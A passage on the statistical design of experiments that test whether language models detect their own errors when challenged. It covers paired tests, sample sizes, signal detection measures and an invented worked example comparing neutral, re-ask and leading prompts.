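The arms share the same first answers, so the analysis should use paired tests. McNemar's test is based only on the questions on which two conditions differ. Stav and colleagues used it to compare first and second answers, and it works equally well for comparing the neutral arm with re-asking.

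In some runs, the researcher should also ask for a confidence rating after the second answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* explains that each confidence level can serve as a separate threshold, which gives several pairs of h and f instead of one. With several pairs, the researcher can test whether doubt varies equally for right and wrong answers, as d′ assumes.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose that a neutral challenge changes 5% of right answers and a presupposing prompt changes 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate answers in each arm, the researcher needs:

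n per arm = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p is their average, 10%. The formula gives:

n per arm = [0.83 + 0.35]² / 0.01 ≈ 140

If the same answers go into both arms, the number of right answers needed depends on how much the changes overlap. About 76 are enough for both arms together if every answer that changes under the neutral challenge also changes under the presupposing prompt, but about 143 are needed if the two sets of changes are unrelated.

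If a model is 95% accurate, a researcher would need about 2,800 questions to collect 140 wrong answers, compared with about 147 questions to collect 140 right ones. An experiment with only a few hundred questions will therefore give a very imprecise estimate of h.

Planted answers and harder questions both reduce the number of questions needed to collect enough wrong answers. At 70% accuracy, 140 wrong answers take about 470 questions. Chen, Qu and Wang aimed for tasks on which first accuracy was between 20% and 85%, with at least 60 right and 60 wrong answers. That is a sensible minimum, but with 60 wrong answers, an estimate of 30% for h has a margin of error of about 12 points. Weak models instead give too few right answers. Zhang's finding that Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones is based on only 230 right answers, and the 95% interval runs from 14.2%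 to 24.3%.

### From counts to a conclusion

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The researcher then runs the five arms, with one wording in each for simplicity.

| Arm | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Gain (points) | f | h | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 40 | 41 | 15 | +0.1 | 5% | 28% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
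| Re-ask | 24 | 25 | 13 | +0.1 | 3% | 19% | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Neutral challenge | 24 | 46 | 24 | +2.2 | 3% | 35% | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Presupposes an error | 120 | 81 | 54 | −3.9 | 15% | 67.5% | 1.49 | 0.29 |
| Presupposes correctness | 8 | 27 | 13 | +1.9 | 1% | 20% | 1.48 | 1.58 |

In the fresh attempts, the model correctly answered 41 questions it had first got wrong, although it never saw its first answers. Two independent attempts have the same expected accuracy, so on average as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In a test set containing only questions the model first got wrong, these 41 changes would look like a correction rate of about 20%.

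The model repeats its right answers more reliably than its wrong ones, so the fresh attempts also have a d′ of 1.06, even though the model had no earlier answer to judge. When d′ is calculated from changed answers, it should therefore be compared with the d′ of the fresh and re-ask arms rather than with zero.

The neutral challenge did better than re-asking because it corrected 21 more wrong answers and lost the same number of right ones. If only the neutral challenge ended with the right answer on 41 questions, and only re-asking did on 20, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The neutral challenge's d′ is 0.49 higher than re-asking's, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 if we treat the arms as independent.

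The presupposing prompt corrected the most wrong answers, so it would have scored highest on a set containing only errors. But it also changed 120 right answers to wrong ones, five times as many as the neutral challenge did. Its d′ is almost the same as the neutral challenge's, but its c is much lower, so the hint made the model more likely to change its answers without making it better at choosing which ones to change.

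Under the neutral challenge, both f and h fall between their values in the two slanted arms, as they should. But the gain of 2.2 points is higher than in either slanted arm, so those arms can't be used as limits on the gain.

The researcher could conclude that this model can tell some of its wrong answers from its right ones, and does so better when asked to judge an answer than when asked the question again. At 80% accuracy, asking it to judge adds about two points, and hinting at an error then subtracts about six. If d′ had stayed near 1.0 in the neutral arm, there would be no evidence of error detection beyond what a second attempt provides. Because each arm used only one wording, these conclusions apply only to the wordings tested.

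### Is any wording neutral?

Liu and colleagues argue that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can sway a model. But the request that used those words also told the model to find the faulty logic if the answer was incorrect, and gave it no matching task if the answer was correct. This imbalance could have caused the extra changes.

Perhaps no wording is perfectly neutral, but a claim about a model's ability to detect errors doesn't need one. If d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, is about the same whether the request implies an error or correctness, it should also be about the same for any request between the two. If d′ varies widely with the slant of the request, no single figure describes the model's ability, and the researcher has to report d′ for each prompt.

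This argument depends on the model going along with the slant rather than reacting against it. The researcher can check this by testing whether f and h rise from the reassuring arm to the neutral arm, and again to the presupposing arm. The researcher can also test whether the model treats being asked as a hint by repeating the neutral arm with a truthful statement that every answer gets the same request.

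A claim about usefulness applies to the exact prompt that people will use, so the neutrality of that prompt doesn't matter.

### Does a neutral prompt favour keeping the answer?

It may well do, as Gemma's readiness to accept its own wrong trivia answers suggests. A critic could say that such a request makes the model seem worse at finding errors than it is, just as a prompt that presupposes an error makes it seem better.

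A model that is usually right should keep most of its answers, so researchers should not adjust the wording to bring c to zero. The tendency to keep answers also depends on their source, as well as the wording. Gemma's c was 1.34 for its own answers, but between 0.14 and 0.78 for answers from another source.

For a claim about ability, d′ is again the right measure because it accounts for a general reluctance to change answers. But the model must change enough answers for d′ to be estimated well. If it changes only two out of 1,000, d′ will be very uncertain, and confidence ratings or the slanted arms will be more informative. For a claim about usefulness, the reluctance should not be corrected for, because a model that notices an error and keeps the answer anyway has not helped the user.

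### What if the leading prompt works?

If the prompt "find the problems with your answer" raises accuracy in a real product, an engineer has good reason to use it, whether or not the gain comes from the model detecting errors.

In the invented example, the presupposing prompt lowers accuracy when 80% of the model's first answers are right. If only 40% were right and the rates stayed the same, it would be the better choice, adding 18.3 points compared with 12.6 for the neutral challenge. The two prompts have the same effect when about 59% of first answers are right.

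The relative harm of different mistakes also matters. Zhang's usefulness measure gives a separate weight to each correct answer that a revision breaks. At 80% accuracy, the presupposing prompt repairs 35 more answers than the neutral challenge and breaks 96 more. It is therefore worth using only if repairing an answer does at least 2.7 times as much good as breaking one does harm. That could be true if an expert checks every change and a missed error would be very harmful.

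A researcher who claims that a leading prompt is useful still has to test it on right and wrong answers in the proportions found in real use, and compare it with re-asking and fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. If the prompt does better, the test shows that it improves that model's results on that kind of task. To claim that the model recognises its own mistakes, the researcher must also show that d′ is higher with the leading prompt than in the re-ask and fresh-attempt arms.
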